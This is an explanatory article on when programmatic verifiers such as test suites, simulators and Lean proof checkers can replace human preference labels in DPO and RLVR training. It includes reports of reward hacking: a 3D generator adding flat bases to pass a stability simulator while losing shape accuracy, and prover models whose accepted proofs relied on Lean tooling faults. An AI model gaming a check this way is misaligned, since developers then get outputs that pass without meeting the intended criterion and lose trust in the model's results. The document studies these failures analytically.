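# When programmatic verifiers can replace human judgment in generating preference labels

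## What preference labels are and who supplies them

A preference label records which of two outputs is better for a given prompt. Developers train large language models on many such labels, partly because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. At first, crowdworkers, visitors to public chatbot sites and sometimes lawyers or other professionals supplied the labels. Developers now hand part of the work to programs. A program can run two pieces of code against the same tests, compare an answer with an answer key, check a proof or simulate a design, and the result can settle which output is better without anyone reading either. A verifier is a program that scores or accepts an output by a fixed procedure, with no person judging the individual case.

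Whether a verifier's label is as useful as a person's depends partly on how training uses the label and partly on how good the person's label is.

### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose a language model writes two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and someone picks one. People choose inconsistently, so the usual treatment assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the higher-scoring answer wins more often but not always. The formula dates from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take it as their model of how people choose. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the hidden rewards of the two answers, it reads

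$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. With no gap the choice is a coin toss; with a gap of 0.7 the better answer wins about two times in three; with a gap of 3 it wins about 95 times in 100.

Two routes lead from a pile of recorded choices to a changed model. On the older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$. They adjust it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

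$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model that developers actually want to improve, the policy, then writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, since the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from.

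Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known formula for the best policy under that penalised objective and solve it for the reward. The reward comes out as $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term is very expensive to compute, but it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy $\pi_\theta$ directly:

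$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

For each answer, the loss takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It subtracts the rejected answer's log ratio from the chosen answer's, multiplies the difference by $\beta$, and converts the result to a probability. The loss is small when that probability is near 1. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has since doubled the chosen answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, the loss is 0.626.

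Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks the opposite way from the label. This is sensible when labels are right, but it means that a wrong label has the largest effect where the policy had the order right. Neither loss depends on where the label came from, so a test suite can replace a crowdworker without any change to the mathematics. This matters in practice because DPO is so common; *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes it as the foundation of modern preference alignment.

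Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the program a larger part. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, which keeps the RLHF objective and puts a verification function $v$ where the reward model was:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

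Here $v$ is a fixed positive number (10 in that recipe) if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. The recipe used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with an answer key and half instructions with a constraint that a program can test. Its developers ran RLVR on a model they had already trained with DPO, so a model can be trained with both methods in sequence.

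*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that RLVR needs neither a reward model nor DPO's pairwise loss. RLVR still uses a weaker form of comparison. In the most common algorithm, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, the policy writes several answers to one prompt and the algorithm measures each score against the group's average. The bigger change is that the verifier scores the policy's fresh outputs throughout training, whereas DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs. A wrong label in a fixed set does limited harm, but under RLVR, a policy that happens to produce a bad output the verifier accepts can produce more like it and receive the full reward each time.

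### How reliable human labels are

People disagree about which response in a pair is better, and sometimes they disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers to questions from their own chat histories. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The sample is small, but these participants had asked the questions themselves, and it is hard to think of better judges of the answers.

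Experts are not obviously more reliable. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written to three deliberately different standards. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, and favoured the document written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time. The lawyers mostly saw different versions of the documents, so differences between the texts may explain some of the disagreement. On a different task, *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% between people on 300 pairs of model answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels and all three agreed on 39.18% of items, compared with the 6.25% expected from guessing. The paper counts this as high consistency, although at least one annotator disagreed on about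 three items in five.

The Bradley–Terry formula treats this disagreement as noise around a shared score. Under that assumption, the lawyers' 66.9% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.7. But there may be no shared score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets with repeated human annotations and found that the disagreement often fell into clusters or opposed camps. Averaging two camps can produce a score that nobody holds, and a verifier cannot match both, so someone has to choose which camp's preference it should match.

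Some errors are also systematic, and length bias is the oldest known case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues found that part of the apparent gain in human preference disappeared once they controlled for length. The size of the effect varies widely. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers are barely longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters against 940. Yang and colleagues found a much larger effect. They regenerated the weaker document in 300 comparisons to reverse which one was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. They don't call all of that bias, since a thorough legal analysis may need more words.

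Human labels favour sycophantic answers less consistently than earlier work suggested. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises that earlier work, which found that users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency in three large sets of human labels, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. It calculated the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points among crowdworkers, 8.6 among visitors to a public chatbot site, and 1.5 in a dataset from annotators in five countries. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim,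 the difference was 23.4 points on the public site and −2.3 in the five-country data. The datasets differ in their people, examples and instructions, so "human preference" is a less stable benchmark than the term implies.

The most serious weakness of human labellers, for the purpose of replacing them, is that they often cannot check the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a planted defect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The tasks they got right took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the ones they got wrong. These programmers were finishing a task rather than labelling pairs, but a labeller comparing two programs has the same reading to do and probably less time for it. The result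 does not simply favour machines, because all the defects had also passed the automatic checks supplied with the task.

Checking another grader's judgments is no easier. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI grader of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in its output and objected to 10% of its correct judgments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human approval will make errors harder to catch, because it favours work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss. The paper does not measure this effect, but the argument follows fairly directly from how the reward works.

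Human judgment is also slow and expensive. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, or between $4 and $32 at the hourly rates the study assigns to them. The settings for *Tulu 3*'s 70-billion-parameter model allowed for 400,000 sampled answers in a 60-hour run. At the lawyers' pace, people would need about 12,800 hours to judge that many. People can't keep up with such a run, so developers who want to apply a human standard during it must use a substitute for human judgment.

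### The kinds of verifier

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual lookup and games as fields where a program can supply the reward. Simulated engineering and robotics add to the list. The programs fall into a few kinds:

- An answer checker extracts the final answer from an output and compares it with a reference answer.
- A test suite runs submitted code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.
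- A proof checker, such as Lean, tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of a logic.
- A simulator computes what a design or a robot's movements would do, and a goal test reads the outcome.
- A physical-law check tests whether an output respects a constraint such as conservation of energy.
- A rule base applies written rules, for example a word limit or a match against a database of facts.

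Many researchers use "verifier" more broadly. Gupta and Joshi include language models that grade other models' answers, and *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, includes people as well. The definition here excludes language-model judges because their standard is encoded in learned weights, which nobody can read as an explicit rule. Using one in place of a person therefore replaces one fallible judge with another. This sometimes works well. *TaP* reports up to 90.33% agreement between a person and a language model, and in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models working under human guidance reproduced a set of human-verified labels better than either people or models did alone. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language-model judge predicted users' choices only 59.6% of the time, and Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved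 a response consisting of a single colon.

### What a verifier has to match

The intended criterion is what the people who set a task want the label to track, whether or not the verifier measures it. A false positive is a bad output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects, as when an answer checker compares text and rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". The Youden index, or J, is the share of good outputs accepted minus the share of bad outputs accepted. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for an uninformative one.

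Whether a label is a false positive or a false negative depends on what the developers intended to reward. In Gupta and Joshi's example, a model reaches a correct answer through faulty steps. Accepting that answer is a true positive if the developers wanted correct answers, but a false positive if they wanted sound reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore understates the problem by naming only one failure mode for RLVR, outputs that pass the check without being correct. It omits false negatives and assumes that everyone knows what "correct" covers.

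Computational scientists, who have to decide how far to trust a simulation, separate two questions that are easy to run together. Verification asks whether a program correctly solves the equations, or applies the rule, that it claims to. Validation asks, against measurements of the real thing, whether those equations or that rule are right for the intended use. A bridge simulation can solve its equations to ten decimal places and still leave out the wind. A test suite can likewise run without a fault and test the wrong behaviour. (In RLVR papers "verification" usually means checking a model's output, which is a different matter.)

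A verifier can therefore replace a person when its labels track the intended criterion at least as well as the person's would on the outputs that training will produce. Matching a person is sometimes easy because people's labels can be poor, as the lawyers and programmers show. The condition about outputs is harder to meet than it looks, because developers can measure a verifier's errors on the model's current answers, but training changes those answers.

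The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, offered an early general answer in 2025. Many tasks are far easier to check than to do, a sudoku being the plain example, and people can widen the difference by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests beforehand. Other tasks go the other way: anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, and finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and it names five properties that make a task so:

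1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The check correlates as tightly as possible with the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank many solutions to one problem, beyond passing or failing each.

Willison (2025) quotes a shorter list from Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, who says it must be possible to start the task over, attempt it many times efficiently, and reward each attempt.

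Both lists concern how well a model will learn from a check, not whether it will learn what its developers wanted. Only the first and fourth properties in Wei's list bear on the second question. The agreement figures suggest that the first already fails for much of what people label. The fourth is close to the condition for replacing a person, but it does not specify whose outputs the correlation should hold on or how strong it should be. Wan and colleagues, who study robots, are less hopeful than Wei. They find that as checks become easier to run, earlier and more frequent, a high score generally gives less information about the task. They accept that explicit rules can provide strong guarantees, but only where the rules, the readings of the robot's state and the assumptions about its physics all represent the task accurately.

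## How a verifier's score becomes a preference pair

A preference label compares two outputs, but a verifier scores them one at a time, so developers have the model generate several outputs for each prompt and run the verifier on all of them. A script then pairs higher-scoring outputs with lower-scoring ones, discards ties and passes the remaining pairs to DPO. No step needs a person, but developers' choices about how each step works determine which of the verifier's results are used to train the model.

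Suppose a prompt asks for a sorting function, and the model writes four programs that pass 10, 10, 7 and 3 of ten tests. Four programs make six possible pairs. If the verifier reports only whether a program passed every test, four pairs are usable, because each perfect program beats each faulty one, and the other two pairs are ties. If it reports the number of tests passed, five pairs are usable, because the program that passed seven tests now beats the one that passed three. If the two scores must also differ by at least five tests, only the two pairs that match a perfect program with the worst one remain. The program that passed seven tests appears in neither, although its bug is probably subtler and more useful to learn from.

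### Pass/fail scores and lost prompts

With a pass/fail score, a prompt yields a pair only if at least one output passes and at least one fails. If each output passes independently with probability $p$, four outputs all pass with probability $p^4$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^4$, so

$$P(\text{usable pair}) = 1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

If a model passes with probability $p$, the chance that four outputs include both a pass and a fail is about 88% at $p = 0.5$, 48% at $p = 0.85$ and 4% at $p = 0.99$. The same procedure therefore produces fewer labels as the model improves over this range. Drawing 16 outputs instead of four raises the yield to 93% at $p = 0.85$, but only to 15% at $p = 0.99$. Developers could also keep sampling until they have both a pass and a fail, which takes $1 + p/(1-p) + (1-p)/p$ outputs on average. This is three outputs at $p = 0.5$, about seven at $p = 0.85$ and about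 100 at $p = 0.99$.

The formula overestimates how many prompts yield a pair, because real prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the model always passes on half the prompts and passes 70% of the time on the rest. Its average pass rate is still 85%, but only 38% of prompts yield a pair. If it always passes on 85% of prompts and never on the others, no prompt yields a pair.

The prompts that drop out are mostly those the model has mastered and those it cannot do yet. Losing the first group does little harm. Without the second, training on the remaining pairs can make occasional successes more frequent, but it cannot teach the model to do something it never gets right unless someone supplies a good output from elsewhere. Discarding ties also makes the verifier's mistakes a larger share of the data, because when all four outputs are good, a pair can arise only if the verifier wrongly rejects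 one of them.

### Finer scores and minimum margins

A score with many possible values produces far fewer ties than a pass/fail score. In its experiments, *BEACON* (2025), a method for deciding how many answers to sample, drops a prompt from DPO training when all 16 answers receive identical scores. This should seldom happen, because the scores come from a learned reward model. With a pass/fail verifier and a pass rate of 99%, the same rule would drop about 85% of prompts.

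With finer scores, the problem is deciding which differences should become labels. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a project that trains small models to transcribe documents, compares all five of its responses to each prompt with one another, which gives ten pairs per prompt and 237,260 candidate pairs in total. It then discards pairs in which both responses score below 800 out of 1,000, because a correct label can still favor a bad response. In the sorting example, the program that passed seven tests is better than the one that passed three, but training on that pair with DPO would make a faulty program more likely.

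Many developers also require a minimum margin between the two scores, which discards a lot of data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) used rubric scores rather than a program's, and raising the minimum margin from one to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. At large margins, more of the winning answers also came from a separate "teacher" model. An experiment that varies the margin therefore also changes the size and source of the training data, which makes it hard to tell which of the three caused a difference in results.

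At the start of training, standard DPO gives every pair the same weight, whether the verifier scored its two answers one point apart or five. The weight on a pair's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer's log ratios. The policy and the reference model are identical at first, so $z = 0$ and $\sigma(-z)$ is one half for every pair. A minimum margin affects training only by determining which pairs are included.

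Discarding pairs whose scores are too close can be worthwhile. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* reports that Rosset and colleagues found in 2024 that filtering by margin beat training on every pair, and *DharmaOCR* cites evidence that pairs with very small gaps pull the model in conflicting directions. A margin makes the most sense when the score is noisy, because pairs with small gaps are then the most likely to be in the wrong order. But a margin that suits one dataset may not suit another. *ξ-DPO* (2026) bases its margin on the policy's preference between two answers rather than on the verifier's score, and it found that the same percentile corresponded to a margin of 0.45 on one dataset and 0.90 on another.

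If the script uses only the ranking of the outputs, the sizes of the gaps between scores are lost. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) points out that DPO then receives only the pairs, so a score that is good at selecting the best output may not produce good training data. Suppose four outputs run from best to worst as A, B, C, D. One verifier ranks them correctly, and another ranks them A, D, C, B. Both pick A. If the script pairs the top output with the bottom one, the first verifier's pair trains the model to avoid D, and the second's trains it to avoid B, the second-best output. But different pairs can also lead to similar results. In the paper's experiments, two ranking rules with only 15% of their pairs in common produced models that scored within 0.014 of each other on all three measures.

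### A complete case: Direct Simulation Optimization

In *DSO*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) carried out the whole procedure with a physics simulator as the verifier. They wanted to improve TRELLIS, a model that turns a single picture into a 3D object, because its objects often look right but fall over. The prompt is the picture, the output is the object, and the intended criterion is that the object matches the picture and can stand.

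The team took about 13,000 models of people, animals and everyday items from Objaverse, a public library of 3D models. Such objects often have two legs or tall, slender shapes and are harder to balance. The team rendered six pictures of each object and had TRELLIS produce four new objects from each picture, for a total of 312,000. Then they placed every generated object upright on flat ground in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and let it settle. An object counted as stable if it came to rest tilted by less than 20 degrees.

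This cut-off turns a continuous measurement into a pass/fail score. An object that tilts by 19 degrees beats one that tilts by 21, but objects that tilt by 21 and 90 degrees tie. The crudeness of these labels probably matters little here, because most objects either stand or topple. On the test pictures, 14.9% of the original model's objects were unstable and the average tilt was 14.14 degrees. If every unstable object had fallen through 90 degrees and the rest had stood perfectly straight, the average would have been 13.4 degrees. That is close to the measured average, which suggests that few objects were borderline.

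Of the 312,000 training objects, 72,000 (23%) were stable. If every picture had that pass rate, about 65% of the pictures would yield a pair. The pass rate on the test pictures was much higher, at 85.1%. The team's preference for difficult shapes may explain some of this difference, but the paper does not account for it.

DPO needs a small change to work on a model like TRELLIS, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, because computing the exact probability of a finished object is impractical. The version of DPO for these models adds noise to a finished object and measures how accurately the policy and the reference model each predict that noise. If the policy predicts it more accurately, the loss treats the object as more probable under the policy than under the reference.

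Li and colleagues also devised an objective that needs no pairs, direct reward optimization (DRO). Leaving out a constant, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(t)\; s(x_0)\; \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the finished object, $x_t$ is the object with noise $\epsilon$ added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the policy's prediction of that noise, and $w(t)$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. The sign $s$ is $+1$ for a stable object and $-1$ for an unstable one, so the policy gets better at reconstructing stable objects and worse at reconstructing unstable ones. Training uses every labelled object, including those from pictures whose four objects all stood or all fell.

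The test used 12 pictures of each of 65 objects held out of training. Besides stability, the team measured how closely each generated shape matched the original, using Chamfer distance and F-score. Chamfer distance measures how far apart the two surfaces lie, so lower is better. The F-score reflects how much of the two surfaces lies within a small tolerance of each other, so higher is better.

| Model | Stable | Average tilt | Chamfer distance | F-score |
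|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRELLIS | 85.1% | 14.14° | 0.0485 | 73.12 |
| Plain fine-tuning on stable objects | 89.5% | 10.22° | 0.0440 | 76.17 |
| DPO | 95.1% | 5.42° | 0.0480 | 73.62 |
| DRO | 99.0% | 1.88° | 0.0440 | 76.17 |

Plain fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the 72,000 stable objects and ignores the rest. It gained 4.4 points, compared with 10 for DPO, so the failures were evidently useful training data. Neither DPO nor DRO reduced shape accuracy. However, the geometry scores for plain fine-tuning and DRO match to every printed digit, which would be a strange coincidence for two separately trained models, so that comparison deserves little weight.

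DRO may outperform DPO because DPO's gradient weight on a pair shrinks as the policy learns to tell the two objects apart, while DRO's stays constant. DRO also uses more data, but that probably doesn't explain its lead, since DPO did about as well with a sixteenth of the dataset as with all of it.

The headline figures come from the same kind of simulation that produced the labels. The test pictures were new, but the team again used MuJoCo to test stability, assuming that every object is rigid and equally dense throughout. The 99.0% therefore shows that the generator learned to make objects that are stable in MuJoCo from unfamiliar pictures, which is weaker evidence about real objects. The team repeated the test in a second simulator, Isaac Gym, where the original model scored 97.3%, the DPO model 99.3% and the DRO model 99.6%. The models ranked the same, but DRO's improvement over the original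 shrank from 14 points to about two. If both simulators received the same objects, at least four in five of the original model's objects that failed in MuJoCo passed in Isaac Gym. The figures don't show which simulator is closer to reality.

Li and colleagues 3D-printed some of the objects and show photographs of the prints standing, but they don't report how many they printed or how many fell. They also tried real photographs as inputs, 30 of alarm clocks and 30 of motorcycles, and again judged the results in simulation. Stability rose from 67.5% to 85.0% for the clocks and from 44.4% to 58.1% for the motorcycles.

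Training for too long led to a small and unusually visible case of verifier gaming. Under DPO, stability kept rising while shape accuracy fell sharply, and the generator eventually began adding a flat base beneath its objects so that they could not topple. The simulator correctly scored these objects as stable, but it did not check whether they matched the picture, which was also part of the intended criterion.

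With DRO, a team watching stability alone could easily have missed such a decline. Between 4,000 and 5,000 training steps, stability barely moved, from 99.0% to 98.7%, while the Chamfer distance nearly doubled, from 0.0440 to 0.0853. The team could tell when to stop because they also compared shapes with the originals, which were not used to make the labels. High stability is also not hard to achieve by itself. Slicing the bottom of each object flat reached 94.2% stability, almost as good as DPO, with a somewhat worse Chamfer distance of 0.0502.

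### Pairs from test coverage

DSO uses the tilt angle only to set the label. In *TB or Not TB*, Nadimi, Filom and colleagues (2025) also used the size of the gap between the two scores in the loss. They trained models to write testbenches, which are programs that feed inputs to a simulated chip design to expose faults. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote two testbenches for each design, and a simulator measured their coverage: how much of the design's code ran, how many of its branches ran, and how many of the behaviours listed in the testbench occurred. The testbench with the higher average coverage became the preferred one. A testbench that failed to compile was rejected, and the team dropped pairs in which both were faulty. This produced 182,870 pairs.

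Their loss replaces DPO's fixed $\beta$ with $\beta^* = \beta f(\text{gap})$, where $f$ rescales the gap to between 0 and 1. A pair's weight in the gradient is then $\beta^* \sigma(-\beta^*\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log ratios. With their setting of $\beta = 0.2$, a pair with the largest possible gap starts with a weight of 0.1, and a pair whose rescaled gap is 0.1 starts with 0.01. Large-gap pairs therefore dominate at first, as the team intended, but the order can reverse later. Once $\Delta$ reaches 20 for both pairs, the large-gap pair's weight has fallen to about 0.004 and the small-gap pair's only to 0.008. The weighting also doesn't depend on how good the winner is, and with only two candidates per design, both may be poor.

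The label also has a weak component. A third of the score comes from the third kind of coverage, and Nadimi and colleagues warn that their results for it show only that a model can write lists that compile, not that the lists are good. The other two kinds measure which parts of the design ran, and a testbench can run every line without checking whether any result is correct.

On a public benchmark, training improved coverage by up to 77.27% over the untrained model. Averaged over 20 attempts, the trained models scored below Claude Sonnet 3.5, although their best attempt was better than its best. The team trained these models on a private dataset, and training on the 182,870 public pairs gave lower coverage. As in DSO, the same quantity was used to label the training data and to measure the result.

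### Pairs from replayed episodes

Episodes from agents that use software tools are harder to label, because each can contain dozens of decisions and the verifier may check only the final result. Pairing a successful episode with a failed one penalises every step of the failure, including the sensible ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends building pairs at the single step where two attempts diverged. For instance, two attempts reach the same web page, where one sets a priority field to High, as the goal requires, and the other sets it to Low. A checker that passes or fails each step supplies the label.

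Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, obtain such pairs without checking individual steps. The model first works through a task once in a simulated environment, and the system saves the state at up to ten decision points. At each point the model proposes two alternative decisions. The system restores the saved state before each one and lets the model finish the episode with no further randomness. A program then passes the run only if it meets every requirement of the task. If one decision led to a pass and another to a fail, the two form a pair, with at most one pair per decision point. DPO trains only on the two decisions, not on the steps that followed.

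Because everything else is the same, a difference in outcome must come from the decision. But the label records which decision worked out better for this model, which is not always the better decision. A sound choice loses if the model makes a mistake later, though it might win once training has removed that mistake.

The method also requires as many as 21 complete runs per task, yet it yielded only 1,150 pairs. Most of the model's improvement came from earlier training on 30,395 successful episodes. Adding DPO raised its scores on three benchmarks from 85.1 to 88.2, from 60.6 to 62.8 and from 52.8 to 56.2. These benchmarks have their own tasks and scoring rules, so the evidence is more independent of the labels than in the other two cases. The gains are small, though. The 3.4-point gain on the third benchmark amounts to three of its 89 tasks, and the score fell by 1.5 points in one category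 of the second benchmark.

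## Exact checkers: proofs, reference answers and test suites

A script that builds preference pairs passes on the verifier's mistakes, so the case for replacing people is strongest where the verifier makes few. Proof checkers make the fewest, followed by answer checkers and then test suites. These programs normally return the same verdict every time, unlike the people who changed their minds after three days. Most of their errors come from something a person or model wrote beforehand: the formal statement of a theorem, the rules for comparing answers, or the tests.

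### Proof checkers

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. The user writes a formal statement and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof. The kernel rejects any proof with a bad step, however persuasive the rest may be. If a model makes two attempts to prove the same statement and the kernel accepts only one, the preference label is about as trustworthy as a label can be. If the kernel accepts both, they tie, even if mathematicians would prefer the one that is easier to learn from.

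A kernel can check proofs that are too long for a person to read. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take one person almost 24 years to read at ten seconds a line and 2,000 working hours a year. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that one of these independent checkers, nanoda, checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

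People still had to confirm that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. This was unusually easy because experts had already vetted a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described their formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody worded it to suit the proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. According to Sutherland's log, the headline theorems also depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption.

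The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition. This gap made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. A week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the file, because of an unrelated bug that already had a fix. Lean's developers pushed a kernel fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

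Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues from the episode that second checkers add little, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. De Moura concludes the opposite, because the false proof needed two separate bugs in two programs. The existing fix to nanoda supports de Moura's view, although a copy one week out of date still accepted the proof.

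Lean has since gained stronger protection. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it is consistent if set theory is. The official kernel checked that proof, so the two are not completely independent. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, says that very few serious kernel bugs were found for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to.

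A model in training can exploit a bug without looking for one, though, because any output the system accepts earns the reward. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a fault in the software around the kernel. In older versions of Lean, one command could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this fault. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends a stricter tool for checking them.

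### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Bugs of this kind are rare and developers can fix them. It is much more common for the kernel to work perfectly on the wrong statement. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3: \quad a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

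Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false, but Lean still compiles it. A model that has to prove it will always fail, while a model that may prove or disprove it can succeed by using zero as a counterexample. Other Lean conventions can also give a familiar formula an unfamiliar meaning. For example, dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 within the natural numbers.

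Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such problems in five benchmarks for theorem-proving models. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 findings. Many findings are only warnings, for instance that a formula divides by something the program could not show to be non-zero, and several versions are copies of one another, so the total is not a count of faulty problems. The firmest findings are the 398 with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

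Defects can make a problem too easy or impossible. An early statement in CombiBench, one of the five benchmarks, contained contradictory assumptions. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a model could prove the theorem without doing the intended mathematics. In ProverBench, another of the five, the error was in the original English problem, which gives the solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ as $x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n$, with $u = y - 2x$. For $n = 1$, this gives $x = 2$, $u = 1$ and $y = 5$, which makes the two sides of the equation 28 and 40. The problem had swapped $x$ and $u$, so even a faithful translation into Lean would have produced a false theorem.

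Careful people often make these mistakes. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports errors in 118 of the 371 entries in ProofNet, a benchmark drawn from university mathematics. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed 50 formal statements by hand, and language models then found mistakes in 11 of them. For seven more, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. The same source reports that Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements, had merged 511 corrections by October 2026. Human review alone is therefore not a reliable safeguard against errors in formal statements.

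The proof checker can help find bad statements. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for writing software together with proofs that it works, used agents to attack its own specifications. An agent tried to prove that the reference program violated a specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that two specifications contradicted each other. After people reviewed each proof, the method had exposed 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 tasks, all since repaired. These attacks find specifications that are too strict, but would miss one that is so loose that it accepts bad programs.

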